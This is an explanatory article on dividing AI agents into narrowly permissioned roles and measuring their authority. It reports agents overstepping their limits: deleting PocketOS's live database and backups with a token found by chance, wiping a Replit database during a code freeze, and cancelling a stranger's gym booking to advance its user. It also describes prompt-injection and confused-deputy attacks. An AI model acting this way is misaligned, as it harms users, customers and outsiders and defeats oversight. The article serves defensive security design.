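# Dividing a general-purpose AI agent into roles with separate permissions

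## How one agent comes to hold too much authority

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. A chatbot can explain how to pay a supplier, while an agent with the right connections can find the supplier's invoice in the mail, compare it with the contract, enter it in the accounts and pay it. Organisations often give one agent many such jobs, because a general-purpose model can attempt all of them and one set of connections is less work to set up than five. A single error or successful deception can then affect everything the agent has access to. One remedy is to divide the work among narrower agents and give each a role, which is a defined job with its own identity, tools, data and permitted actions. Most of the thinking behind this remedy is decades older than AI agents and comes from bookkeeping, military secrecy and the shared computers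 of the 1970s.

### What an agent's authority consists of

A language model on its own only produces text. In May 2026, six national cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on the systems that let a model act. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* lists the components of these systems as tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows, along with the privileges an agent needs to use them.

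When an agent pays an invoice, the model generates a payment request, and a tool, which is ordinary software, turns the request into a call to the bank's API (application programming interface, which lets other programs use a service). The call includes a credential, which is a password, key or token that identifies the caller. The bank's system checks the credential and either makes the payment or refuses it. The data an agent can read also matter, because the agent can disclose them and because what it reads can affect what it does next.

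Authority is everything a participant can bring about, by any route open to it, whatever its instructions say. An agent's authority depends much more on which credentials it can reach and which systems accept them than on the model, so the same model can be harmless in one company and able to empty the bank account in another.

A permission is narrower than authority. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines it as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read a file as opposed to permission to write to it. The system that holds the file enforces the permission. An agent's authority includes all its permissions and can go well beyond them, for instance when a file it is allowed to read contains a key that grants more access.

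### Instructions and permissions

An instruction such as "Do not delete records" is part of the text the model works from, and whether the agent complies depends on how the model handles that text in a given run. If the agent's credential doesn't include the right to delete, the database rejects the deletion regardless of how the model handled the instruction.

In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* relates what happened on 24 April, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was given routine work in a test environment, found a credential that did not match, and began fixing the problem without being asked. It used an API token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's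 cloud provider, and in nine seconds erased both the live database and the backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that rental firms lost bookings, and some could not find the records of people who had arrived to collect a car.

According to Railway (2026), the agent found that long-lived, account-scoped token on a developer's machine. Nobody had given it the token for the task. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the token was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. Nothing malfunctioned on Railway's side. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that its API had always worked this way: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs" (a mutation is an operation that changes data). The API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from a deployment script.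 A customer who made the same deletion in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API offered no way to undo it. Railway has since recovered the data, contrary to Techzine's earlier report that part of it was beyond full recovery, and has given API deletions the same 48 hours.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the model generated a text saying it had "violated every principle I was given". That line made the headlines, but a model's explanation after the event is only more output from the same model, and is weak evidence of what produced the original call. More usefully, the text also said that the agent had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test environment. If that is even roughly right, a stricter rule against deleting live data would have changed nothing, because the agent had not classed the volume as live data. An instruction works only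 when the model recognises that it applies. A permission check works without that recognition, because the receiving system compares the credential with the operation and allows or refuses it.

A similar incident happened in July 2025, before the one at PocketOS. The software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the development platform Replit, and it deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but its access to the database had not changed to match.

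Instructions are still useful. The six agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, together with deny lists and limits in the API that hold when the rules fail. But permissions can also fall short, by blocking one route to an outcome and leaving another open. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines a coding agent whose "Plan" mode blocks its ordinary file editor but leaves it a command line, from which it can change the same files. Finding out an agent's authority therefore takes more than listing its permissions.

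### How authority accumulates

An agent usually accumulates too much authority without anyone deciding to grant it. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, written by an executive at the identity-management company JumpCloud, describes how this happens. A team wants to show that an agent is useful, so it connects the agent through an existing account or API key. When the pilot succeeds and moves into production, the original token stays active, and new tasks bring broader permissions. It also becomes harder to find out who is responsible for the agent, particularly if it began as someone's experiment outside the IT department. Some agents inherit the permissions of the employee who created them and keep running after that employee moves to another position.

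A company's procedures for employees who change jobs or leave include withdrawing their old access. An agent does neither, so those procedures never remove its permissions. People add permissions when a task fails without them and someone complains, but nobody complains about a permission that is no longer needed.

Suppose an agent starts out reading invoices. It gets access to the mailbox so that it can answer suppliers' queries, then permission to edit supplier records because addresses keep changing, and, at the end of a busy quarter, permission to release small payments. Each step is defensible, but together they let the agent change a supplier's bank details and send money to the new account, a combination no one would have approved on the first day.

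Letting an agent use an employee's account is particularly risky. Organisations tend to give employees broad permissions because knowledge of the job, the slowness of manual work and the prospect of dismissal also restrain them. Many people could delete a shared folder but never come close to doing so. An agent using the account has the same permissions without those restraints. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference session, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

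How common this is remains uncertain. JumpCloud surveyed 800 IT leaders in the United Kingdom and the United States. In 83% of their organisations, accounts belonging to software outnumbered employees, and only 21% had controls to govern such accounts. A quarter required human review before an AI system took a high-risk action, down from 40% six months earlier. JumpCloud sells products for managing accounts, so its figures are better evidence of a trend than of exact levels. The six agencies, which have no products to sell, describe the same habits. They give two examples of permissions that are too broad from the outset: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

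### The purchasing agent

In the agencies' fullest illustration, an organisation deploys an agent to manage procurement approvals and vendor correspondence on its own. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contract repository, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's outputs and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's excessive privileges. By sending carefully worded requests, the attacker gets contracts modified and payments approved, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, and the attack is discovered late because the audit logs look legitimate, showing a trusted agent acting under its own identity.

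The scenario is hypothetical and the agencies cite no real incident, though its elements are ordinary. The agencies correctly present it as a case of the confused deputy, but the same agent could lose the same money in two other ways, and each of the three needs a different defence.

An agent can make mistakes without any outsider being involved. It might pay an invoice twice, or approve a contract based on a clause that the model made up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that language models often fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions, and that an agent can also satisfy its goal in a way nobody wanted. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart. PocketOS is another case of an agent going wrong without an outsider's involvement.

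Prompt injection requires an outsider, but the outsider doesn't need access to any system. The agent reads text that it mistakes for instructions and follows. For example, a vendor's email could contain a sentence directing that payments for all open invoices go to a new bank account. Felipe Fernandez, chief technology officer of the security company Fortinet Federal, explained at the conference MeriTalk covered that whatever an agent retrieves from a website or receives from a tool can become part of the context the model uses for its task. The model receives the employer's orders and the stranger's email as one body of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from information. In the agencies' example, a phishing email induces a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. ITPro reports that security researchers demonstrated a real attack, in which they manipulated GitHub's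 Agentic Workflows into fetching information from private code repositories and posting it in public comments. They did this through a routine issue, the kind of report that users file about a piece of software. The attack worked because one agent could reach both the public page and the private code.

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to use its permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it the right to write files anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's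 billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy spends much of the paper looking for the line of code at fault and cannot find one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone else gave the compiler its new right. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have been enough, since other sensitive files were in the same directory, and barring the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the customer's and its own, and had no way to specify which authority applied to which file.

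Like the compiler, an agent that works for many people can use its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent write access across its devices' file systems to install software updates. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to.

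The request was not disguised, and the agent understood it correctly. This is why it helps to distinguish the confused deputy problem from injection, even though an attacker can combine them. Injection concerns how a stranger's words come to count as an instruction, while the confused deputy problem concerns whose permissions apply when the agent carries out an instruction from any source. A more capable model may make fewer errors and follow fewer planted instructions. It is less likely to help with the firewall logs, because the record of whether this person may delete them is in another system, and something has to look it up and enforce the answer. In all three cases, however, the agent's authority limits the loss.

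### Two older rules

Least privilege is the principle that each participant should hold only the permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out for programs as well as people, with accidents in mind at least as much as attacks, because a program with few privileges can do little damage when it goes wrong. Their example from outside computing was the military "need to know" rule, under which even an officer with a high clearance sees only the documents the officer's work requires. Tymshare's compiler violated the principle because it needed to write one file but had the right to write to a whole directory, and the PocketOS token violated it in much the same way.

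The purchasing agent shows a limit of the principle. If its job is to approve contracts and pay vendors, the smallest set of permissions for that job still includes both. The agent should lose its access to the personnel files, but that would not prevent the fraud in the agencies' scenario.

Separation of duty is the rule that a sensitive outcome requires two or more distinct participants. David Clark and David Wilson took it from commercial practice and made it central to a model of computer security in 1987. They illustrated it with a purchase, in which one person authorises the order, another records that the goods have arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment. A single clerk who does all four can order from a company that does not exist and pay it, but when four people divide the steps, the same fraud requires collusion.

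Like that single clerk, the agencies' purchasing agent corresponds with the vendor, can alter the contract, and approves the payment. Replacing it with four agents would satisfy Clark and Wilson's rule only if none of the four could complete a purchase alone, and that condition is easy to get wrong.

### What the agencies advise

The six agencies say that organisations should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest examining a repetitive task before automating it, since reducing or dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than using an agent.

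Taken literally, this rules out the purchasing agent, because approving payments is sensitive and not low-risk. Yet the same guidance gives a good deal of advice on high-stakes actions, including human approval beforehand, and recommends separate agents for different functions with strict boundaries between them. That advice is slightly at odds with the limit to low-risk work. The controls may be meant as a second line of defence, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself. It seems at least as likely that the agencies expected many organisations to exceed the limit and wanted them to have some protection when they did. In either case, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly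 and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

Anyone responsible for an agent like the one in the purchasing scenario must therefore choose whether to limit it, divide it, or not use an agent at all. Limiting it means removing the permissions the job does not need and accepting whatever danger the job itself contains. Dividing it means that one agent reads vendors' mail and another pays them, but this creates more components to secure and a longer chain of decisions to untangle after a mistake. Without an agent, a person or a conventional program could do the work, or the organisation could stop doing it.

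## Listing what the agent can change

An organisation has to find out what an agent can currently do before it can limit the agent, divide it into roles or decide to do without it. PocketOS wrote safety rules for its coding agent without knowing that the agent could delete the live database.

### The PocketOS token

Crane, the founder, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing. He writes that he had created the token only to add and remove custom domains (web addresses for the company's services) with Railway's command-line program. The agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. "We had no idea," Crane writes of the token's wider permissions, and he says the company would never have stored it if it had known.

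Railway knew what its tokens permitted, Crane knew why he had made this one, and anyone who used Cursor knew that the agent could read files and run commands, but nobody had put these three facts together.

The same call erased the volume's backups, because Railway kept them inside the volume. Crane complains that Railway buried this fact in its documentation. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite, but Crane seems not to have known about those either.

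Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have made a narrower token. He writes that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has unlimited access. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project and even one environment within it. PocketOS had the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious to users creating a token.

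Each of them has a point. The tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, and he describes control over particular kinds of access only for the separate sign-in that Railway offers to outside apps. A token confined to the test environment would have prevented the deletion. But managing a live service's domains requires a token that works in the live environment, and from Abdelwahab's description, such a token might well have deleted the volume too. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway is reassessing how finely its customers can limit a token.

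Abdelwahab also notes that Railway already had many protections, which the agent skipped by calling the API directly. The dashboard delayed deletions, for example, and customers could review a batch of changes before any took effect. Each of these protected only one route to the database. For AI tools he recommends a newer connection with a fixed set of operations and short-lived tokens that are never stored on disk, and he claims that an agent using it cannot go rogue. That can only be true if the agent has no other route. An agent that also has a command line can still call the API, as the PocketOS agent did, if there is a forgotten token on the same machine.

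### Making the inventory

An inventory would have caught this if it had listed outcomes and the people and programs able to bring about each one. The first step in making such a list is to identify the systems the agent can reach. Some are easy to name because somebody connected them on purpose, such as the mail, the accounts software, and the code repository. The rest depend on where the agent runs, and include files on the same machine, saved logins, keys in configuration files, the internal network, and any other agents it can start or send work to.

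For each credential, the inventory should record which operations the receiving system allows with it. The credential's intended purpose is a poor guide, so the information has to come from the system's documentation or from testing the credential on a disposable resource.

The next step is to list the outcomes the agent can cause, though people often list systems or tools instead. Ugochukwu (2026), in *Designing Safe Agent Permissions*, traces most agent failures to authorising a whole integration at once. A note that an agent "can call the Railway API" doesn't specify whether it can delete a volume. A list of tools has much the same fault. Chen and colleagues, whose *AuthorityLens* gives a detailed method for this kind of inventory, found that running commands was the most important tool in each of three coding agents. That tool gives an agent access to file utilities, databases, network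 clients and deployment software. An agent with three tools, one of them a command line, may therefore have more authority than an agent with thirty narrow ones.

To keep the entries precise, Chen and colleagues write each outcome as a contract that specifies the target, the starting conditions, what counts as completion and what must remain intact. For instance, a deployment is complete only when the running application has changed, so updating the code repository is not enough. Replacing a credential means activating the new one and retiring the old one. The contracts also keep intermediate steps out of the list. Requesting and approving a payment contribute to the outcome, which is the money arriving in the account.

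Their own list has seven themes, which can serve as prompts for somebody else's:

- files and content
- the environments in which programs run
- machines, networks and services
- identity and access
- software development and delivery
- data systems
- applications and business records

Reading protected information is itself an outcome. Separate entries for test and live systems are also useful. At PocketOS, an inventory with a single entry for "delete a volume" would have hidden the important distinction between test and live volumes.

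The slowest step is listing every participant, or group of participants, that can cause each outcome. It helps to work backwards from the system that holds the resource, identifying which credentials it accepts for the operation and who can use or read them. An agent that lacks a permission may still have a stored credential, a command line that reaches the same resource, or the ability to start another agent with broader access. It may also be able to edit a script that a more privileged program will run later. An agent with any of these routes belongs on the list, even if it has been instructed not to use them.

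Each group on the list should include only the members it needs. Chen and colleagues count a person as a member only if the group needs a fresh decision from them each time it acts. If a finance director has to approve each payment, she belongs to the group that makes payments. If she only authorised the agent's connection to the bank last year, that connection is part of the agent's surroundings and the agent pays alone, though many organisations would say that the director approved its payments.

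At PocketOS, the entries for deleting the live database and erasing the backups would both have listed whoever managed the company's Railway account, as well as the coding agent acting alone.

Showing that an agent can do something is much easier than showing that it can't. One successful trial shows that an agent or group can bring about an outcome. A refused request shows only that one route is blocked, so establishing an entry such as "the agent cannot delete this" or "the agent needs a reviewer for this" requires ruling out every other route. These entries are the most likely to be wrong, so the inventory should record what somebody checked for each one.

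### Three measures of authority

A finished inventory can run to hundreds of lines, which makes two arrangements hard to compare. Chen and colleagues reduce it to three numbers. They introduce these with an example of three small banks and a single outcome, a client receiving compensation in an account.

In bank A, the case handler has no access to payments, and nobody can pay the client. In bank B, the case handler can pay the client directly. In bank C, the case handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve one, so the client gets the money only if both act.

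All three numbers depend on what the paper calls a minimal sufficient coalition, a group that can bring about an outcome but could not do so if any one member left. Bank A has no such group. In bank B the group is the case handler alone, and in bank C it is the case handler and the reviewer. If a colleague in bank B stands beside the case handler during the payment, the pair is not a minimal sufficient coalition, because the case handler does not need the colleague.

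**System Authority** is the share of listed outcomes that at least one group can bring about:

System Authority = outcomes that some group can realise ÷ all listed outcomes

With only one outcome on the list, it is 0 in bank A and 1 in banks B and C.

**Authority Separation** is the average size of the smallest sufficient group, taken over the outcomes that some group can realise:

Authority Separation = sum of the smallest group sizes ÷ number of realisable outcomes

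Authority Separation is 1 in bank B and 2 in bank C. It is undefined in bank A because there is nothing to average. Giving the case handler access to payments therefore raises System Authority, and adding the reviewer raises Authority Separation without changing what the bank can do.

**Principal Authority** belongs to a single participant, which the paper calls a principal and which can be a person or an agent. For each outcome *x*, let *d* be the size of the smallest minimal group that contains participant *p*. The participant scores 1/*d* for that outcome, or 0 if no minimal group contains it. The measure is the average of these scores over all *n* listed outcomes:

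Principal Authority of *p* = (1/*n*) × Σ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*)

The case handler scores 0 in bank A, 1 in bank B and 1/2 in bank C, where the reviewer also scores 1/2.

These scores don't have to add up to 1. Suppose an administrator can delete a database alone, and two clerks can also delete it if they act together. The administrator scores 1 and each clerk scores 1/2, for a total of 2. Authority Separation for this outcome is 1, because the smallest group that can delete the database has one member. The two-clerk procedure doesn't change this value as long as the administrator can act alone. In practice, systems often have an official procedure that requires two people and also a key that works by itself.

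The same reasoning applies over time, since agents start and stop and reviewers are sometimes absent. Chen and colleagues consider every situation that a configuration permits and take the smallest group that succeeds in any of them. If a system requires a reviewer's approval on weekdays but lets the agent pay alone at weekends, the payment counts as something the agent can do alone.

### What the measures found in three coding agents

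Chen and colleagues applied the measures to a total of 13 configurations of OpenCode, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They listed 599 outcomes and worked out who could bring about each one in each configuration. To do this, they used the products' source code and experiments in simulated environments with synthetic data and credentials. The table gives the results.

| Configuration | Realisable outcomes (of 599) | Realisable by one participant alone | Authority Separation |
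|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask | 597 | 318 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Auto | 597 | 318 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, Default with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 1.692 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 2.672 |
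| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.092 |
| Gemini, Plan with Model Review | 76 | 11 | 1.947 |

In its Ask mode, Codex requires the user's approval for some actions. The assistant can bring about 318 of the 597 possible outcomes (53%) by itself and needs the user for the other 279. Full Access mode removes the approval requirement, so the assistant can bring about all 599 possible outcomes by itself. Only two of these, a password change and the activation of a group membership, were not possible in Ask mode.

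The assistant's Principal Authority in Ask mode follows from the same counts. It scores 1 for each of the 318 outcomes, 1/2 for each of the 279, and 0 for the two that nobody can realise:

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 = 0.764

In Full Access the figure is 1.000. The user's score in Ask mode is (279/2)/599, or 0.233, all of it from the power to withhold approval. Someone who switches to Full Access gives up that power and gains almost nothing except fewer interruptions.

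Auto mode replaces the user's approval with that of a second AI model, called Guardian. The first two measures are the same as in Ask mode, because the same number of outcomes still require two participants. But Guardian can act as well as review. It can bring about 134 outcomes alone, 104 of them reads of protected information, and its Principal Authority of 0.457 is almost twice the user's in Ask mode. The inventory therefore needs to list a reviewing agent separately.

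A mode's name is a poor guide to what the agent can change. OpenCode and Gemini both offer a Plan mode for working out a change before making it. Chen and colleagues found that OpenCode's Plan mode, which leaves the agent its command line, can realise the same 537 outcomes as its Build mode. A single participant is enough to realise each outcome, and none requires the user. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line, and the number of realisable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

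Gemini's other modes have the same 552 outcomes and differ only in who has to take part. Default requires the user's confirmation for 473 of them, Auto-edit for 382 and Yolo for seven. Model Review adds an AI reviewer for all but 11 outcomes, which finish before the review takes place.

Chen and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that a control can reduce authority by closing routes to an outcome, as Gemini's Plan mode does, or by requiring more participants on the routes that stay open, as Model Review does. If a control closes one route but leaves another that the same participant can use alone, it changes how the work gets done without reducing that participant's authority. To make an outcome impossible, an organisation has to close every route to it, but it can lower one agent's authority without going that far. At PocketOS, deleting the token from the developer's machine would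 have been enough to take that route away from the agent, even though other people could still have deleted the database.

### Replication and separation

When an organisation divides an agent's work, it adds agents, which can affect authority in two ways. In authority replication, the added agent can make a change alone that another agent could already make alone. In authority separation, the change requires both agents to act together.

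Adding a second agent and adding a reviewer both appear as one more box on a system diagram, but they affect the scores differently. Suppose agent A can bring about an outcome alone. If the organisation adds agent B with the same permissions, A and B each score 1, and the smallest group that can bring about the outcome still has one member. If it instead adds a reviewer R, whose approval A needs to proceed, A and R each score 1/2, and the smallest group has two members.

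Replication often happens automatically. A Codex assistant can spawn further assistants to share its work, and these inherit its permissions and approval settings. However many it spawns, each has the same Principal Authority score as the original (0.764 in Ask and Auto, 1.000 in Full Access), and the original's score doesn't change.

Agents with different job titles can still have the same authority. OpenCode can delegate to an agent called Explore, which sounds harmless and whose role is to look around a codebase. Chen and colleagues give Explore a Principal Authority of 0.896, the same as the main agent's, because it has the same access to the command line. Explore can bring about all of the 537 outcomes on its own.

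Gemini's Generalist helper matches the main assistant in every mode that has a command line. The Investigator helper can only read, and scores 0.115 without Model Review. The CLI Help helper scores 0. An agent that delegates can therefore pass on all, part or none of its authority, depending on which routes the new agent has.

Running several copies of an agent with the same permissions is riskier than running one, although they can finish a job faster. Each copy can make a damaging mistake by itself, and each reads material that might contain planted instructions, so an attacker needs to deceive only one of them.

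Separation lowers the original agent's score, while replication does not. Turning on Gemini's Model Review in Yolo mode, for example, lowers the main assistant's Principal Authority from 0.916 to 0.468 and gives the reviewer 0.450. An organisation can distinguish the two changes without calculating scores by checking whether the first agent can still bring about the outcome alone after the second is added. If it can, it has lost no authority over that outcome. This check works equally well on an agent split into several roles.

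### Limits of the measures

All the percentages depend on the list. The 599 outcomes suit coding agents, and only 62 of them concern applications and business records. A list written for a purchasing agent would be quite different and would give the same agent different scores. Adding outcomes that an agent could never realise would also lower its System Authority. The percentages are useful for comparing two configurations against the same list, but they aren't enough on their own to determine whether an agent is safe.

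To compare the products fairly, the study also gave each one the same surroundings, including the same credentials. Readers therefore can't look up their own agent's authority in the results. A stray token like the one at PocketOS would appear in the figures only if the evaluator had already found and included it. The versions also matter because Chen and colleagues tested fixed copies of products that change often.

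Missing a route can only make the evaluator underestimate what the system can do, as measured by System Authority, or overestimate how many participants are necessary, as measured by Authority Separation. Both errors make the system look safer than it is. Principal Authority can be too high or too low, because a newly discovered route may raise one participant's score and make another participant unnecessary.

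The measures count an outcome that an agent could bring about only in some rare state of the system as much as one it brings about every hour. That is reasonable for a security inventory, because an attacker will look for the rare state, but the scores can't be used to estimate how often anything will go wrong.

The measure also doesn't account for how well a reviewer reviews. Chen and colleagues count a reviewer as a full participant whether or not it is careful or independent of the agent it checks, and they acknowledge that people accept most of the permission requests they see. In the table, Gemini's Yolo mode with Model Review has an Authority Separation of 1.993, higher than the 1.857 of Default mode without it. Yet a person has to confirm 473 outcomes in Default mode and only seven in Yolo mode, where an AI model reviews nearly everything else. Whether that is an improvement depends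 on whether the model or the person is better at catching mistakes, which the measure doesn't capture.

Finally, every outcome has the same weight. Deleting a scratch file counts as much as wiping a company's records, so an agent could score low while holding the one power that would ruin its owner. The method allows unequal weights, but an organisation has to choose them itself, based on who each outcome would harm and whether anyone could undo it.

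## Judging actions by who is affected and whether they can be undone

An organisation has to grade the outcomes in its inventory before it can decide which ones an agent may bring about alone. The two main criteria are whom an outcome affects and whether anyone can undo it. The chance of an error also matters, but it is much harder to estimate. Few people, for example, would have predicted what happened at an Australian gym in August 2026.

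### The gym booking

Andrew, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products to businesses, wanted a place in one of his gym's popular morning classes. He found booking a chore, so he gave the job to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks by itself. He was running it with Anthropic's Claude. ABC News in Australia reported the result on 10 August, and other outlets retold it.

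The agent discovered that the booking software did not enforce the gym's limit on how far ahead members could book. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, the agent booked Andrew into a class months early, but Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* describes only an offer to do so. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week and asked whether he could move up. The software did not check whether a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it, and the agent tested this by cancelling someone else's. It told Andrew, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1," and added that "you've moved from #4 to #3 already".

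Andrew asked the agent to put the person back. It replied, "I have no way to restore them," and explained that the member would have to rejoin the list. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, that meant joining at the back, behind Andrew. The agent apologised, and Andrew had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw. IBTimes UK found nothing to suggest that anyone told the removed member why the booking had disappeared.

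The story rests on what Andrew told ABC and on the agent's quoted messages. The supplier told ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters. The outlets also disagree about Andrew's final place. IBTimes UK reports that he took first, but the agent's own message puts him third, which is where he would be after the removal of one person ahead of him. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* raises the suspicion that stories about agents going too far suit AI companies because they make the technology look powerful. That seems a weak reason to doubt this story, because servers commonly fail to check who is making a request, and exploiting that fault takes no remarkable skill.

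On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the case, based on ABC's report. The agency classifies the removal as specification gaming, which means achieving an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to have a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where third-party services or other users may be involved.

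Limiting the agent to low-risk tasks would not have prevented the harm, because booking a gym class is about as low-risk as a task can be. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the request "innocuous". The harm came from one of the actions the agent could take while booking the class. An organisation therefore has to grade each outcome separately, because it would have approved this task if it had graded only the task as a whole. The directorate's advice about other users is more useful, because it depends on who else the action could affect.

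### Who is affected

An agent's actions can affect three groups of people. Users asked for the task, chose to rely on an agent, and usually see the result first. Colleagues and customers have records in the systems the agent works on and some way to complain to the organisation, though it may never have told them about the agent. Outsiders have no dealings with whoever runs the agent and never agreed to its use. Which group a person belongs to depends on whose agent it is. The removed member, for example, was a customer of the gym but an outsider to Andrew.

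A single outcome can affect all three. The deletion at PocketOS hurt the company, the car rental firms that were its customers, and people collecting their cars, who had probably never heard of PocketOS.

An organisation that counts only its own losses will grade harm to outsiders too leniently. An outsider bears the risk of an agent's actions and gets none of the benefit, whereas Crane, who nearly lost his company's records, had chosen to use an agent and stood to gain from it. Being an outsider doesn't make an injury worse, though, and Crane had more at stake than someone who lost a place in a queue for a fitness class.

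For each group, the grader should estimate how many people the outcome could affect and how badly. The number should be based on the worst plausible run, because an agent that normally edits one record may be able to edit them all. Severity depends on who is affected as well as the amount of money. A mistaken £200 charge may annoy one customer but make another miss a rent payment, and the agent's owner won't know which customer is in which position.

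The grader should then ask whether the people affected would notice and whether they could object, because the answers determine whether anyone will correct a mistake. A user who gets the wrong class on the wrong day complains quickly, but someone who disappears from a waiting list may assume that the class filled up. Even a member who noticed would have had no reason to suspect another member's software, and would probably have complained to the gym, which had not done anything.

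The law may not help much either. IBTimes UK describes offences in Australia's Criminal Code that cover unauthorised access or changes to data, all of which require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew had only asked whether he could move up the list, and IBTimes UK knew of no charges. When the people affected are unlikely to notice an error or have nobody to complain to, a lack of complaints doesn't show that the agent is working well, so the organisation has to look for errors itself.

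### Whether anyone can undo it

Reversibility has at least four parts, though people tend to treat it as a yes-or-no matter. The parts are whether someone can restore the earlier state, how long that takes, who pays for it, and what has happened in the meantime.

PocketOS got its deleted data back, but too late for customers already standing at a rental counter. Much of the harm fell on people who had no part in the decision to use the agent, and recovering the database did not restore the bookings they lost in the meantime. Judging the deletion only by whether the earlier state could be restored would miss this harm and class the deletion as reversible.

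It also matters who can undo an action. Andrew's agent could remove a person from the list but could not put one back. Gym staff might have been able to restore the place by hand if someone had told them before the class. An organisation should count an outcome as reversible only if a particular person or program can reverse it and would be alerted in time.

The sender of an email can follow it with a correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses email to external parties as its example of an action that is hard to reverse. It contrasts this with scheduling a meeting, which an agent can simply reschedule. But a meeting is easy to move only while it is some way off. Moving it ten minutes beforehand disrupts the plans of people who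 are already on the train.

If an agent refunds the wrong customer, the company can get the money back only if that customer cooperates, so the payment may be irreversible. But the loss is a known sum that the company can limit in advance, and it falls on the company, which chose to use the agent. Many irreversible actions are tolerable for these reasons. If the agent instead refuses a refund that is due, the company can easily reverse the decision, but the customer has to notice the error, argue and wait.

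Having a backup does not guarantee that a deletion can be undone. At PocketOS, the call that made the deletion also erased the backups. A usable backup is out of reach of the credential that can delete the original, and someone has recently tried restoring from it. Recovery also has a deadline. Under Railway's 48-hour limit, a deletion made at 6 p.m. on Friday is permanent by the time staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

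An agent that can only read a database can still affect the people whose details are in it, although people often treat read access as safe because it changes nothing in the database. Once someone who should not have seen a medical record has read it, removing their access only prevents further reading. Disclosing a diagnosis is also harder to repair than leaking a password, which a company can replace in minutes. IMDA notes that an agent with read-only access "cannot impact the database", but it lists access to sensitive data as a separate risk, which rises if the agent has a memory that persists between sessions.

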